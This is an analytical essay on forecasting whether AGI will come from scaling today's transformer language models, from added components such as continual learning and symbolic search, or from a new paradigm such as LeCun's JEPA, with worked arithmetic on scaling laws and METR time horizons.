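Rush took his side of the bet because he was interested in S4, a state-space model, and wanted to believe that a small laboratory could come up with something radically new. But in a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast, he already expected to lose. He argued that companies avoid major changes because they have to plan very large training runs years ahead. Chip designers then build hardware around the transformer, which makes alternatives even harder to explore. Frankle told Latent Space in 2023 that he couldn't wait to collect on the bet and that fundamental improvements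 in architecture are rare.

Forecasters have favoured Frankle by very different margins. In November 2025, 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) put the chance at 98%. In April 2026, the Manifold market, which uses play money, stood at 64%. Small numbers of participants may explain some of the gap. The spread of mixed architectures between the two dates may also have contributed, since traders had asked whether those would count. The headline wording does not explain the gap, because Metaculus' "transformer models" is if anything narrower than "Transformer-like", which should have made its figure lower.

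The answer depends on what counts as a transformer. Venigalla told Frankle in the same podcast that much of the bet depended on what counts as attention, and Frankle replied that Rush had better be generous. According to one trader on Manifold, Rush accepts mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parts for each token, as long as the parts are transformers.

Models that mix in state-space layers are harder to classify. In *Beyond Standard LLMs*, Raschka considers Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear to be transformers with state-space components, and IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 2 to be state-space models with transformer components. He concedes that one could put all four in a single category.

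Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* offers a more exact rule. A network is a transformer if it combines information from different tokens mainly through attention. The rule includes linear attention, a variant that needs less compute, but excludes Mamba, a family of state-space models. Glukhov's *What Comes After LLMs?* explains that Mamba-2's developers showed that a state-space model and a restricted form of linear attention can perform the same computation. The rule could therefore count only one of two mathematically equivalent networks as a transformer.

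Companies also keep the designs of their strongest models secret. In March 2026, Lambert estimated about a 50% chance that one of three leading closed models used recurrent layers, and called this a total guess. If he is right to be that unsure, the public may not know what kind of model leads the benchmarks when the bet ends.

Whoever wins the bet, the result will reveal little about the three paths. Frankle would win if the leading model in January 2027 were a transformer that keeps learning from its users and updates its own weights, even though many people think AGI requires that addition to the current paradigm. Rush would win if the leader were a pure state-space model with fixed weights, trained on the same text and by the same methods as today's transformers, even though almost everything about the current paradigm except the architecture would have survived.

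One trader on Manifold stopped betting on Rush's side because he expected researchers to largely abandon the search for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. The bet cannot measure progress from reinforcement learning, such as reasoning models.

### Fixing the definition beforehand

A forecaster can change her probability for continuation just by defining the term differently. Suppose she gives a 35% chance that the first AGI will be a larger version of today's transformers, 25% that it will be a transformer that updates its weights during use, 20% that it will consist mostly of state-space layers but otherwise resemble today's models, and 20% that it will have no language model at its core. If continuation means a transformer with fixed weights, she gives it 35%. If the weights must be fixed but the architecture doesn't matter, she gives it 55%, and if any large pretrained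 network counts, she gives it 80%.

If she chooses among these definitions after AGI arrives, she can claim to have been right in most cases. *Value Leakage* (2026), a paper on how language models' values affect their answers, includes an example of this problem in a model's written reasoning about whether AGI will arrive before 2035 through the current paradigm. The model estimates a 40% to 50% chance of AGI by that date under a fairly strict definition, but does not decide whether a language model with "significant new components" would count as scaling or as a paradigm shift. With that question unresolved, a preference for one side of the argument can easily change the final estimate.

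Letting experts decide what counts as a new paradigm only postpones the dispute. One Manifold market on whether AGI will need a breakthrough beyond transformers resolves based on published research, technical records and statements by leading researchers. Those researchers may well disagree about what was "fundamentally new", as they do now.

Written criteria help settle what counts as a new paradigm, but people can still disagree about whether a model meets them. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* requires, by the end of 2026, a design that is meaningfully different from a standard transformer, has a significant advantage in some important respect, and is roughly equal on most other tasks. Its rules allow diffusion models to qualify but exclude mixture-of-experts models. When the market stood at about 28%, an automated trader estimated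 75%, arguing that the state-space model Mamba-3 already seemed to meet all three conditions. Another participant told it to check the criteria again.

The two were arguing about whether one named model met three written conditions, a much narrower question than whether a paradigm has ended. A forecaster can narrow disputes about the three paths in the same way by writing down the baseline date, how she would classify each borderline design she can think of, and who will judge the ones she missed. For example, she could define the current paradigm as the training methods in use at the end of 2026, applied to any architecture, and count a system as a hybrid if its weights are lastingly updated after deployment.

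## The view that the current paradigm is enough

People who think the current paradigm is enough argue that simple methods have kept improving with scale for decades, and that this improvement will carry over to most of the work people do. They don't have to believe that language models learn the way people do.

### Where the argument comes from

In 2016, before anyone had built a large language model, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote about "prosaic AGI", a system that could replicate human behaviour and be built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He put the chance of building one at "over 10%", which he thought was high enough to justify working out how to make it safe. His main evidence was that learning algorithms with a lot of computing power had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required researchers to understand thinking first.

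In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a stronger conclusion from 70 years of AI research. He argued that built-in human knowledge helped at first and then held progress back, while general methods kept improving as computing became cheaper. Chess researchers tried for years to program human understanding of the game into their machines, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same course 20 years later, with search and self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained expert knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

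Sutton's history supports learning and search in general, a wider category than language models. He wanted "agents that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a network trained on the web contains much of what people have discovered. He also chose only examples in which more computation eventually won, and didn't count the general methods that received more computation and still failed.

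Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applies the lesson directly to today's models. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said that he still held the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis, which he had written down in 2017. It holds that clever new methods matter little compared with the amount of compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scale, and enough numerical stability for training to run smoothly.

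Amodei's favourite evidence is the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early OpenAI language models. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow body of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web and began to do tasks that nobody had trained it for. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, a crude form of regression. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise similarly as developers extend it from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

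Patel asked why companies build practice environments for individual office programs if their models can learn in general. Amodei answered that the environments are meant to provide variety, not to cover every skill. He conceded that models need far more text than any person reads, and called this a puzzle that probably doesn't matter. He placed pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning, because a network starts from random weights and a newborn brain does not. A trained model can also learn from the text in its context, and he compared a million tokens of such text to days or weeks of human learning.

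He thinks these ingredients "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He also expects gaps and says Anthropic is working on continual learning. If a system turned out to need lasting weight updates to be transformative, his prediction would have come true by the hybrid path.

### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's average error from its size and its training data. Researchers fit the equation to small training runs and use it to plan large ones. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and arrived at

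L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here L is the average penalty per token during pretraining, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is an estimate of the penalty that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable.

For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the second term is about 0.08 and the third about 0.16, so L is about 1.94. Making both the model and the data ten times larger takes roughly a hundred times the compute and lowers L to about 1.81. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token then rises from 14.4% to 16.3%.

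The equation gives developers good reason to expect returns from a larger run before they pay for it. But the returns shrink quickly, since a hundredfold increase in compute only halved the removable error. The equation also doesn't predict which new abilities a drop from 1.94 to 1.81 will bring. Genewein and colleagues consider scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but note that simple ones sometimes break down.

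Patel pointed out that nobody has published a comparable law for reinforcement learning. Amodei replied that scores on mathematics contests and a wide variety of other tasks rise log-linearly with the length of training, so each tenfold increase in length adds about the same number of points. If he is right, steady progress requires compute to grow exponentially.

### How fast effective compute is growing

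Training compute has grown exponentially so far. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute used in the largest training runs grew fourfold a year over the past decade. The DeepMind estimate of about tenfold growth a year includes a factor of 1.5 for better hardware and 2.5 for higher spending, which multiply to a similar rate of 3.75.

Algorithmic efficiency, which contributes the remaining factor of 3, matters most for the dispute about paradigms. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gain to many small changes, with only a few breakthroughs as large as the transformer. If that continues, developers can keep getting more from each chip without a new paradigm.

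If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would be a thousand times larger in three years. If spending on hardware stopped growing and the other two trends continued, it would grow only about 90-fold in that time (1.5 × 3 = 4.5 a year, and 4.5³ ≈ 91). A forecaster who extends the tenfold rate is therefore predicting that investors will keep increasing their spending, as well as that engineering progress will continue.

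### Measured progress

The best-known measure of how much extra compute improves models comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. A METR team that included Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The researchers timed people on software and research tasks, gave the same tasks to models, and fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate against task length. A model with a two-hour horizon passes most ten-minute tasks and few day-long ones, and it isn't reliable on two-hour tasks because it fails half of them.

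The team found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the analysis with a larger set of tasks and found that the doubling time depends heavily on the starting year.

| Trend measured from | Doubling time | Growth if it lasts two more years |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | about 13-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | about 48-fold |
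| 2024 | 89 days | about 300-fold |

The last column is simple arithmetic, and its results depend heavily on whether the recent acceleration is real. Some of that acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, even though the models hadn't changed.

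William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives another reason for caution. He re-analysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it barely rises for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models' time horizons crossed this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 (about 3.5 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 (about an hour), so a doubling time measured across it probably overstates how fast the underlying ability grew. Above 30 minutes, the relationship is close to the one METR assumed, so Fithian's result casts less doubt on estimates of progress since then.

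METR ran short of long tasks that the best models couldn't do. Of its 31 tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

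*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published in November and includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

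A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale and does not depend on human completion times. Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. Epoch estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the scores together. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one make it possible to place the two on the same scale.

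On this index, Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) a score of about 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) 150, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 167. Scores rose by about 10 points a year between the first two models and about 16 a year between the last two, so the best evidence available in late 2026 shows no general slowdown. However, the points have no natural meaning, and nobody knows what score a system would need to run a company or a laboratory.

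### Whether the inputs will last

Developers might run out of text first. Epoch AI researchers led by Pablo Villalobos estimated in 2024 that the stock of public human-written text was around 300 trillion tokens and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. That stock is about 20 times the 15.1 trillion tokens on which the K2 Team pretrained its largest model. If developers increased data and model size in proportion, 20 times the data would support about 400 times the compute. If compute grew fourfold a year, it would reach that level in a little over four years.

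People who hold the continuation view expect other data to make up for the shortage. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past it fairly smoothly by having models generate their own experience in simulations and in the real world. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks already works this way. It is less clear where developers would find such data for work whose results nobody can check quickly.

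Power and chips set a looser limit. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be possible by 2030, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. They expected electricity and chip production to be the tightest constraints. By their estimate, training compute could grow fourfold a year until the end of the decade if the funding is available.

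Even Amodei won't buy compute as though the trend were certain. He told Patel that companies have to order data centres a year or two ahead. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and at that rate it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If he ordered compute to match and revenue grew only fivefold a year, the company would go bankrupt. Spending on compute could therefore slow while the methods were still working.

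The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a different objection, about the cost of the newer kinds of scaling. During pretraining, a model gets a correction at every token. During reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens before it gets feedback on whether its answer was right, so each unit of compute teaches it much less. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord read OpenAI's published charts as showing that matching the gain from 100 times more computation at answering time would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Companies could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a small part of the budget, but not once it costs as much as pretraining. Letting a model reason for longer avoids the training cost but adds a computing cost every time the model is used.

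A METR experiment gives this some support. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers compete publicly. METR estimated that each 1% speedup takes people about 16 hours of work, which it valued at about $2,500. The agents could spend up to $10,000 per run, and the best two achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. Human work became the better value above a budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. The agents started from code that volunteers had already improved dozens of times, so the easy gains were gone. METR also considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

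Epoch AI replies to Ord that the burden of long inference is temporary, because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a fixed benchmark score has fallen between fivefold and thirteenfold a year. This is a good answer for abilities that models already have, since a result that is expensive in 2026 should be cheap by 2028. But prices for a fixed score don't show whether the next ability will be affordable when it first appears, which is where Ord's objection is strongest. If each advance costs ten times as much as the one before, falling prices will only delay the point at which developers run out of money.

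### From the trend to transformative AI

In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a country of geniuses in a data centre was likely if the scaling laws held for only another year or two. That sentence combines two claims, that the measured trend will continue and that it leads to transformative AI. Almost all the evidence about loss curves, compute and time horizons concerns the first claim. Someone who is 90% sure that the trend will continue, and gives it a 50% chance of leading to transformative AI if it does, should put 45% on both together.

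The AI Futures Project, the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, relies on the second claim when it extends METR's trend to much more capable systems and adds the effect of AI speeding up AI research. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes the project calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Witkin thinks we can learn almost nothing about such systems from it. He points to differences between the test's tasks and real work that METR's own researchers list: a program can score every task, no task involves working with or against other agents, and few tasks punish mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource.

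Someone who holds the continuation view can accept all of this and still expect models to make the same progress on office work, only later. Suppose a model's time horizon on messy office work is an eighth of its horizon on METR's tasks. An eighth is three doublings, so if both horizons double every four months, office work lags by a year.

That answer fails if real work improves more slowly, and Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it does. He compared forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside the companies. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks in OpenAI's own research that its models could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. This record covers only four months at one company, and Anthropic has not released comparable data.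 If the gap keeps widening, the lag will grow every year instead of staying fixed.

Amodei has doubts about the same point. He told Patel that he was very confident about tasks whose results can be checked, such as coding. His one fundamental uncertainty was about work like planning a mission to Mars, making a basic scientific discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, or writing a novel. He is almost sure that AI will be able to do this work too, because he already sees skills carry over to it from checkable tasks.

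METR's November results are a discouraging early sign for that prediction. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The results are from a single point in time, so they show that judgement is behind but not whether it is catching up.

Sarma and colleagues propose that people with longer timelines should reconsider if AI systems complete multiweek software projects on their own. Supporters of continuation also need to say what evidence would change their minds. A good reason to give up the first claim would be if several developers trained models with, say, a hundred times more effective compute, and loss and benchmark scores improved less than the earlier curves predicted. A slowdown caused by a lack of money or electricity wouldn't be enough, because the methods might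 still have worked with more of both.

Amodei has described what would prove him wrong on the second claim. Models would master everything that can be checked, and some of that skill would transfer, but much of the remaining work would stay out of reach. In METR's terms, horizons on coding tasks would double another five or six times, but researchers would still find no use for the evaluations that models design. If more varied practice tasks didn't help either, the current paradigm would not be enough, even if the benchmark trend were entirely real.

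## The view that the current paradigm needs additions

Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that the current paradigm will not reach human-level AGI, but cite no survey. Supporters of the hybrid path disagree about what to add. The main candidates are symbolic search, learned world models and learning after deployment.

### Learning on the job

The best-known argument that models need to learn after deployment comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, a 2025 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast, he described spending perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated the results 5 out of 10. A human editor might start at that level too, but she would notice what the audience liked and improve over the following months, whereas the model began every session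 with the same abilities.

Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. In a comment on the essay, one of the writers of *AI 2027* gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2028, because he expected AI that writes code to speed up the research.

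In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel based another argument on the practice environments he later questioned Amodei about. He argued that training models in them to use office software is pointless if models will soon learn it on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

That dilemma is overstated, because a company that expects a better learner in three years can still profit from teaching its models to use spreadsheets now. Patel also concedes that it makes sense to teach common tools once and copy the result. His better argument is that jobs require skills that nobody can teach in advance. A biologist told him that part of her work was judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and Patel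 thinks most jobs are full of small tasks like this one.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar diagnosis in an October 2025 conversation with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He compared a model's context, the text it is currently processing, to what a person takes in during a day. He suggested that the brain distils some of that into lasting changes during sleep, a phase language models lack. He imagined a model that reviews what happened, writes itself practice material and trains a small set of weights for each user. He expected work on this and other gaps to take about a decade, and guessed that the result would still be a giant neural network trained much as today's are.

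Karpathy has since become more enthusiastic about AI agents. He called them "slop" in October but reversed his view two months later, according to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). In May 2026 he joined Anthropic's pretraining team (Fortune, 2026). But his reversal was about how well agents write code, which they can do without learning on the job.

### How a model might keep learning

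The simplest remedy leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds software that saves notes on what worked and retrieves them for later tasks. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests this approach with agents that learn from deployment feedback. On 23 consecutive tasks from its results, with four attempts at each, Mistral Large succeeded in 2 of 92 attempts without a memory store and 22 with one. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 13 without the store and 19 with it. The store helped the weaker model a lot, but both models still failed in more than three-quarters of their attempts with it.

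Other methods change the weights. Because ordinary retraining can overwrite old skills, many researchers train only a small add-on called a low-rank adapter. Suppose the weights of one layer form a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers. The developer freezes them, trains two thin grids of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. The two thin grids contain 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as the original. Karpathy suggested giving each user an adapter like this.

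*CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that also uses rehearsal, storing an agent's experiences from deployment and training on them again later so that it learns more from each one. The paper cites an earlier finding that forgetting gets worse as language models grow, which is evidence against the view that scale will solve the problem.

Language models can have trouble retaining even simple facts. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers wrote twenty facts, far fewer than a new employee learns in a morning, into Qwen3 models one after another and tested whether the models could still use the earlier ones. In some cases a model still gave a fact a raised probability, so some trace of it remained, but the model could no longer use it.

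In test-time training, a model adjusts its weights just before it answers. It learns from the input itself, for example by predicting parts of it, so nobody has to supply correct answers. Google's Nested Learning extends this idea. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) explain in *Introducing Nested Learning* that a standard transformer has two kinds of memory: attention, which handles the immediate context, and other layers, which store what the model learned in pretraining. Their design, Hope, adds intermediate memory blocks that update at different rates. According to the full paper, *Nested Learning* (2025), Hope also learns the rule it uses to modify itself.

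Behrouz and Mirrokni report that Hope predicted text and answered common-sense questions better than a standard transformer. Outsiders have had little chance to check these results because, according to the unofficial reproduction *HOPE*, no official code or weights exist. The reproduction's model has only 30.6 million weights, about 1/12,000 as many as the largest *K2-Horizon* model. Researchers who adapted the method to images for *VisionHOPE* (2026) had to limit the size of the self-updates to keep them stable.

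Learning in deployment also faces a commercial obstacle. Customers and auditors certify one particular version of a model, so changing the model loses that certification. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies this loss, rather than computing time, as the main drawback. It proposes letting a model update its weights within limits that training provably cannot cross, while the released file stays the same.

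All these experiments fall well short of Patel's standard, an AI video editor that understands his audience after six months as well as a human editor would.

### Joining networks to symbolic search

Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks are poor at applying abstract rules. For example, a network trained on examples of addition may fail on unfamiliar numbers that a person who understands addition could add. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he called for hybrid systems that combine learning with explicit symbols, stored knowledge and reasoning over models of the world.

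François Chollet created the ARC puzzles to test abstract reasoning. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. A model that scores well after enormous amounts of practice may therefore be skilled without being very intelligent.

Chollet's preferred remedy is program synthesis. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A synthesis system searches for a short program that does this for every example, then runs the program on a new grid. With 50 possible operations at each step, there are 50⁶, or about 15.6 billion, six-step programs. If a neural network narrows the choice to five likely operations at each step, only 15,625 remain. Genewein and colleagues likewise argue that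 search in general fails on almost all realistic problems unless something guides it.

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems, is the clearest example of the combination. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) describes the system. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step.

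In a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, Lean tracks what the prover may assume and what remains to be proved.

1. The network reads the current state and suggests several tactics, short commands that each carry out one step. It also estimates how much work remains.
2. A sensible first tactic writes the two numbers as 2k and 2m. Lean accepts it and returns a new goal, to show that 2k + 2m is twice some whole number.
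3. The network might propose k as that number. Lean then asks for a proof that 2k + 2m = 2k, which is false in general, so this branch leads nowhere.
4. The search tries another branch with k + m. Ordinary algebra proves that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), no goals remain, and Lean certifies the proof.

A language model created AlphaProof's training problems by translating about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and reinforcement learning made successful steps more likely. An inaccurate translation could still be useful practice, since Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement. On the hardest problems, AlphaProof also used a form of test-time training, generating many variants of the problem and training on them before it found a proof.

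At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after people had translated them into the formal language of Lean, a proof checker. DeepMind's geometry system solved a fourth, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Some problems took up to three days. A year later, a version of Gemini won gold with 35 points, working entirely in ordinary language and within the contest's four and a half hours. Gold therefore did not require a formal proof checker, even though AlphaProof had relied on one.

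Checkers remain valuable for research, where nobody knows the answer in advance. Genewein and colleagues list several mathematical results from 2026 that came with Lean proofs. A checker establishes with certainty whether a formal proof is valid, even when the model could have written the proof without a checker.

### Planning with a learned world model

A world model lets a system try out actions before taking them. DeepMind's MuZero (2020) did this for board games and Atari games. One network turned the current position into an internal state. Another predicted the next state and any reward for each possible action, and a third estimated which actions were promising and how well the game was likely to end. MuZero searched through imagined sequences, took the best first action, then planned again from the real result. It matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being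 given the rules to plan with.

Planning for a business or a laboratory is harder because there are many more possible actions and the model's errors build up. If each predicted step has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a ten-step prediction is entirely right about 60% of the time and a fifty-step prediction about 8%. Frequently checking predictions against real results helps, but less so when an early mistake can't be undone.

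Some world models are learned from video. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a scene that a user or an AI agent can move around in, and keeps it consistent for a few minutes. Genewein and colleagues say that reliable world models may instead emerge inside networks during training. Developers would then not need to add them separately, and the continuation view would be right about planning.

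### How many breakthroughs

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, takes a position between continuation and the hybrid view. At an Axios event in December 2025, he said that developers must push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key component of AGI and could be all of it. But he guessed that AGI would take one or two more breakthroughs. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, he named three gaps: models stop learning after training, they plan poorly over long periods, and they can win Olympiad medals but still get some elementary problems wrong.

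Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start Safe Superintelligence, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that a deeper problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He would expect another student, who does well after 100 hours, to have the better career. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away, but did not say how many breakthroughs it would take.

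These statements are hard to compare because a "breakthrough" has no fixed size. Hassabis' three gaps might have a single cause, such as the poor generalisation Sutskever describes, or each might need several inventions. Sutskever's remedy might build on pretrained models or make them unnecessary, so it is also unclear which path it would belong to.

### Whether longer context and tools are enough

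Nathan Lambert replied to Patel in August 2025 that language models don't have to learn as people do. He argued that a model with fixed weights will behave as though it had learned if developers supply enough relevant context.

Some arithmetic from Patel's interview with Karpathy supports him. Meta's Llama 3 has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its weights hold roughly 0.07 bits per training token. For each token in its context, it stores about 320 kilobytes, some 35 million times as much. A model can therefore use a document in its context much more precisely than one from its training data. Karpathy calls what a model retains from training a "hazy recollection".

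At 320 kilobytes per token, a million tokens take up 320 gigabytes. A job that produced a million tokens a week would fill about eight terabytes in six months for a single user. Newer designs store less per token or process only part of the text, and agents often replace old text with a summary. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

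In a reply to Patel's June essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that an inability to learn on the job was usually not what held models back. He wrote that in software engineering, models could not yet match a person given three hours. METR's later measurements support his view, since the time horizon of the best models rose to about 12 hours without lasting weight updates. However, METR's tasks are largely self-contained, so they don't test whether a model can match someone with months of experience at one company.

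Tool use complicates the case for adding symbolic methods to the current paradigm. When a model writes and runs a Python program, it uses exact symbolic computation for part of the task, and Marcus argued in 2025 that such systems had vindicated him. By late 2026, code interpreters are a standard part of the current paradigm. Marcus could therefore be right that networks need symbols, and supporters of continuation could also be right that developers have already supplied them.

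### What would count against the hybrid view

Patel expects that by 2030 companies will have made significant progress on continual learning and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars from AI, but won't have automated all knowledge work. He predicts he will then say that AGI also needs "X, Y, and Z". He defends adding requirements in this way as learning from experience, because in 2020 he would have been certain that a model like Gemini 3 could automate half of knowledge work.

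A forecaster who can always name another missing piece can't be proven wrong, because she can take any failure as a sign that AI needs one more addition and any success as a sign that the last one worked. She can reasonably change her mind about what jobs require, but to make a testable prediction, she has to name the addition, the failure it should fix and a deadline.

If a model with frozen weights and ordinary notes edited Patel's videos for six months and improved as much as a human editor, that would count against her view, because it would show that the job doesn't require lasting weight updates. She would also be wrong if models could retain new facts and skills for a year without losing old ones but still didn't get better at their jobs.

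A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast site proposed a test that researchers could run much sooner. They would train similar models on different numbers of practice environments, then measure how quickly each model picks up unfamiliar tasks after release, without further training. If models trained on more environments learned faster, and the effect grew with scale, the training that Patel regards as a sign of weakness would be teaching models how to learn.

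Once a system with an addition does transformative work, researchers could remove the addition, give the remaining model the same compute and training time, and compare it with the original system. If the simpler model does the work equally well, the addition was unnecessary and the continuation view was right.

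## The view that a new paradigm is required

People who expect a new paradigm think that nothing added to today's systems will be enough, because the language model at their core learned in the wrong way. They disagree about what went wrong, and any one of their objections could be right even if the others are wrong. Yann LeCun objects to what language models predict, and Richard Sutton and David Silver object to where the data come from. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, objects to the learning algorithm itself.

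### LeCun's case against predicting tokens

LeCun led AI research at Meta until November 2025. He accepts that language models are becoming very good at writing code, but told Wired that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

One of LeCun's older arguments is that a language model's errors build up. The model writes one token at a time, so one bad token can send the rest of an answer off course. If each token has a 0.1% chance of doing this irreparably, independently of the others, a 1,000-token answer stays on course about 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer almost never does. Reasoning models have undermined this argument, because they often do better when they write more, which lets them correct earlier mistakes. Errors also build up when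 planning with a learned world model, which is LeCun's alternative.

LeCun's argument about data has held up better. He estimates that a large language model trains on about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through the eyes alone, at roughly two megabytes a second over 16,000 waking hours. He concludes that text cannot supply what a child learns about the physical world. But bytes are a poor measure of useful information, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, and children born blind still learn to reason.

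He also argues that next-token prediction does not carry over to video. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary has at most a few hundred thousand entries, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A model trained to predict each pixel also uses much of its capacity on unpredictable details, such as the movement of leaves in the wind.

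### How a joint-embedding model learns and plans

LeCun's alternative, which he set out in 2022, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder network turns each image or clip into a list of numbers called a representation. A second network, the predictor, takes the representation of one clip and estimates the representation of what comes next. For a robot, it also takes the action in between. Training reduces the squared distance between the estimate and the real thing:

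‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

Here x is the first clip, a the action, y what followed, E the encoder and P the predictor. The encoder can lower this error by leaving out whatever the predictor cannot predict. Ideally, it omits the leaves and keeps the position of the cup the robot has to pick up.

On its own, this objective has a useless solution called collapse, in which the encoder gives every clip the same representation and so every prediction is perfect. Meta's V-JEPA 2 avoids this by taking its targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. LeJEPA, a later design by LeCun and Randall Balestriero, trains the encoder to spread its representations out in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud that is equally wide in every direction.

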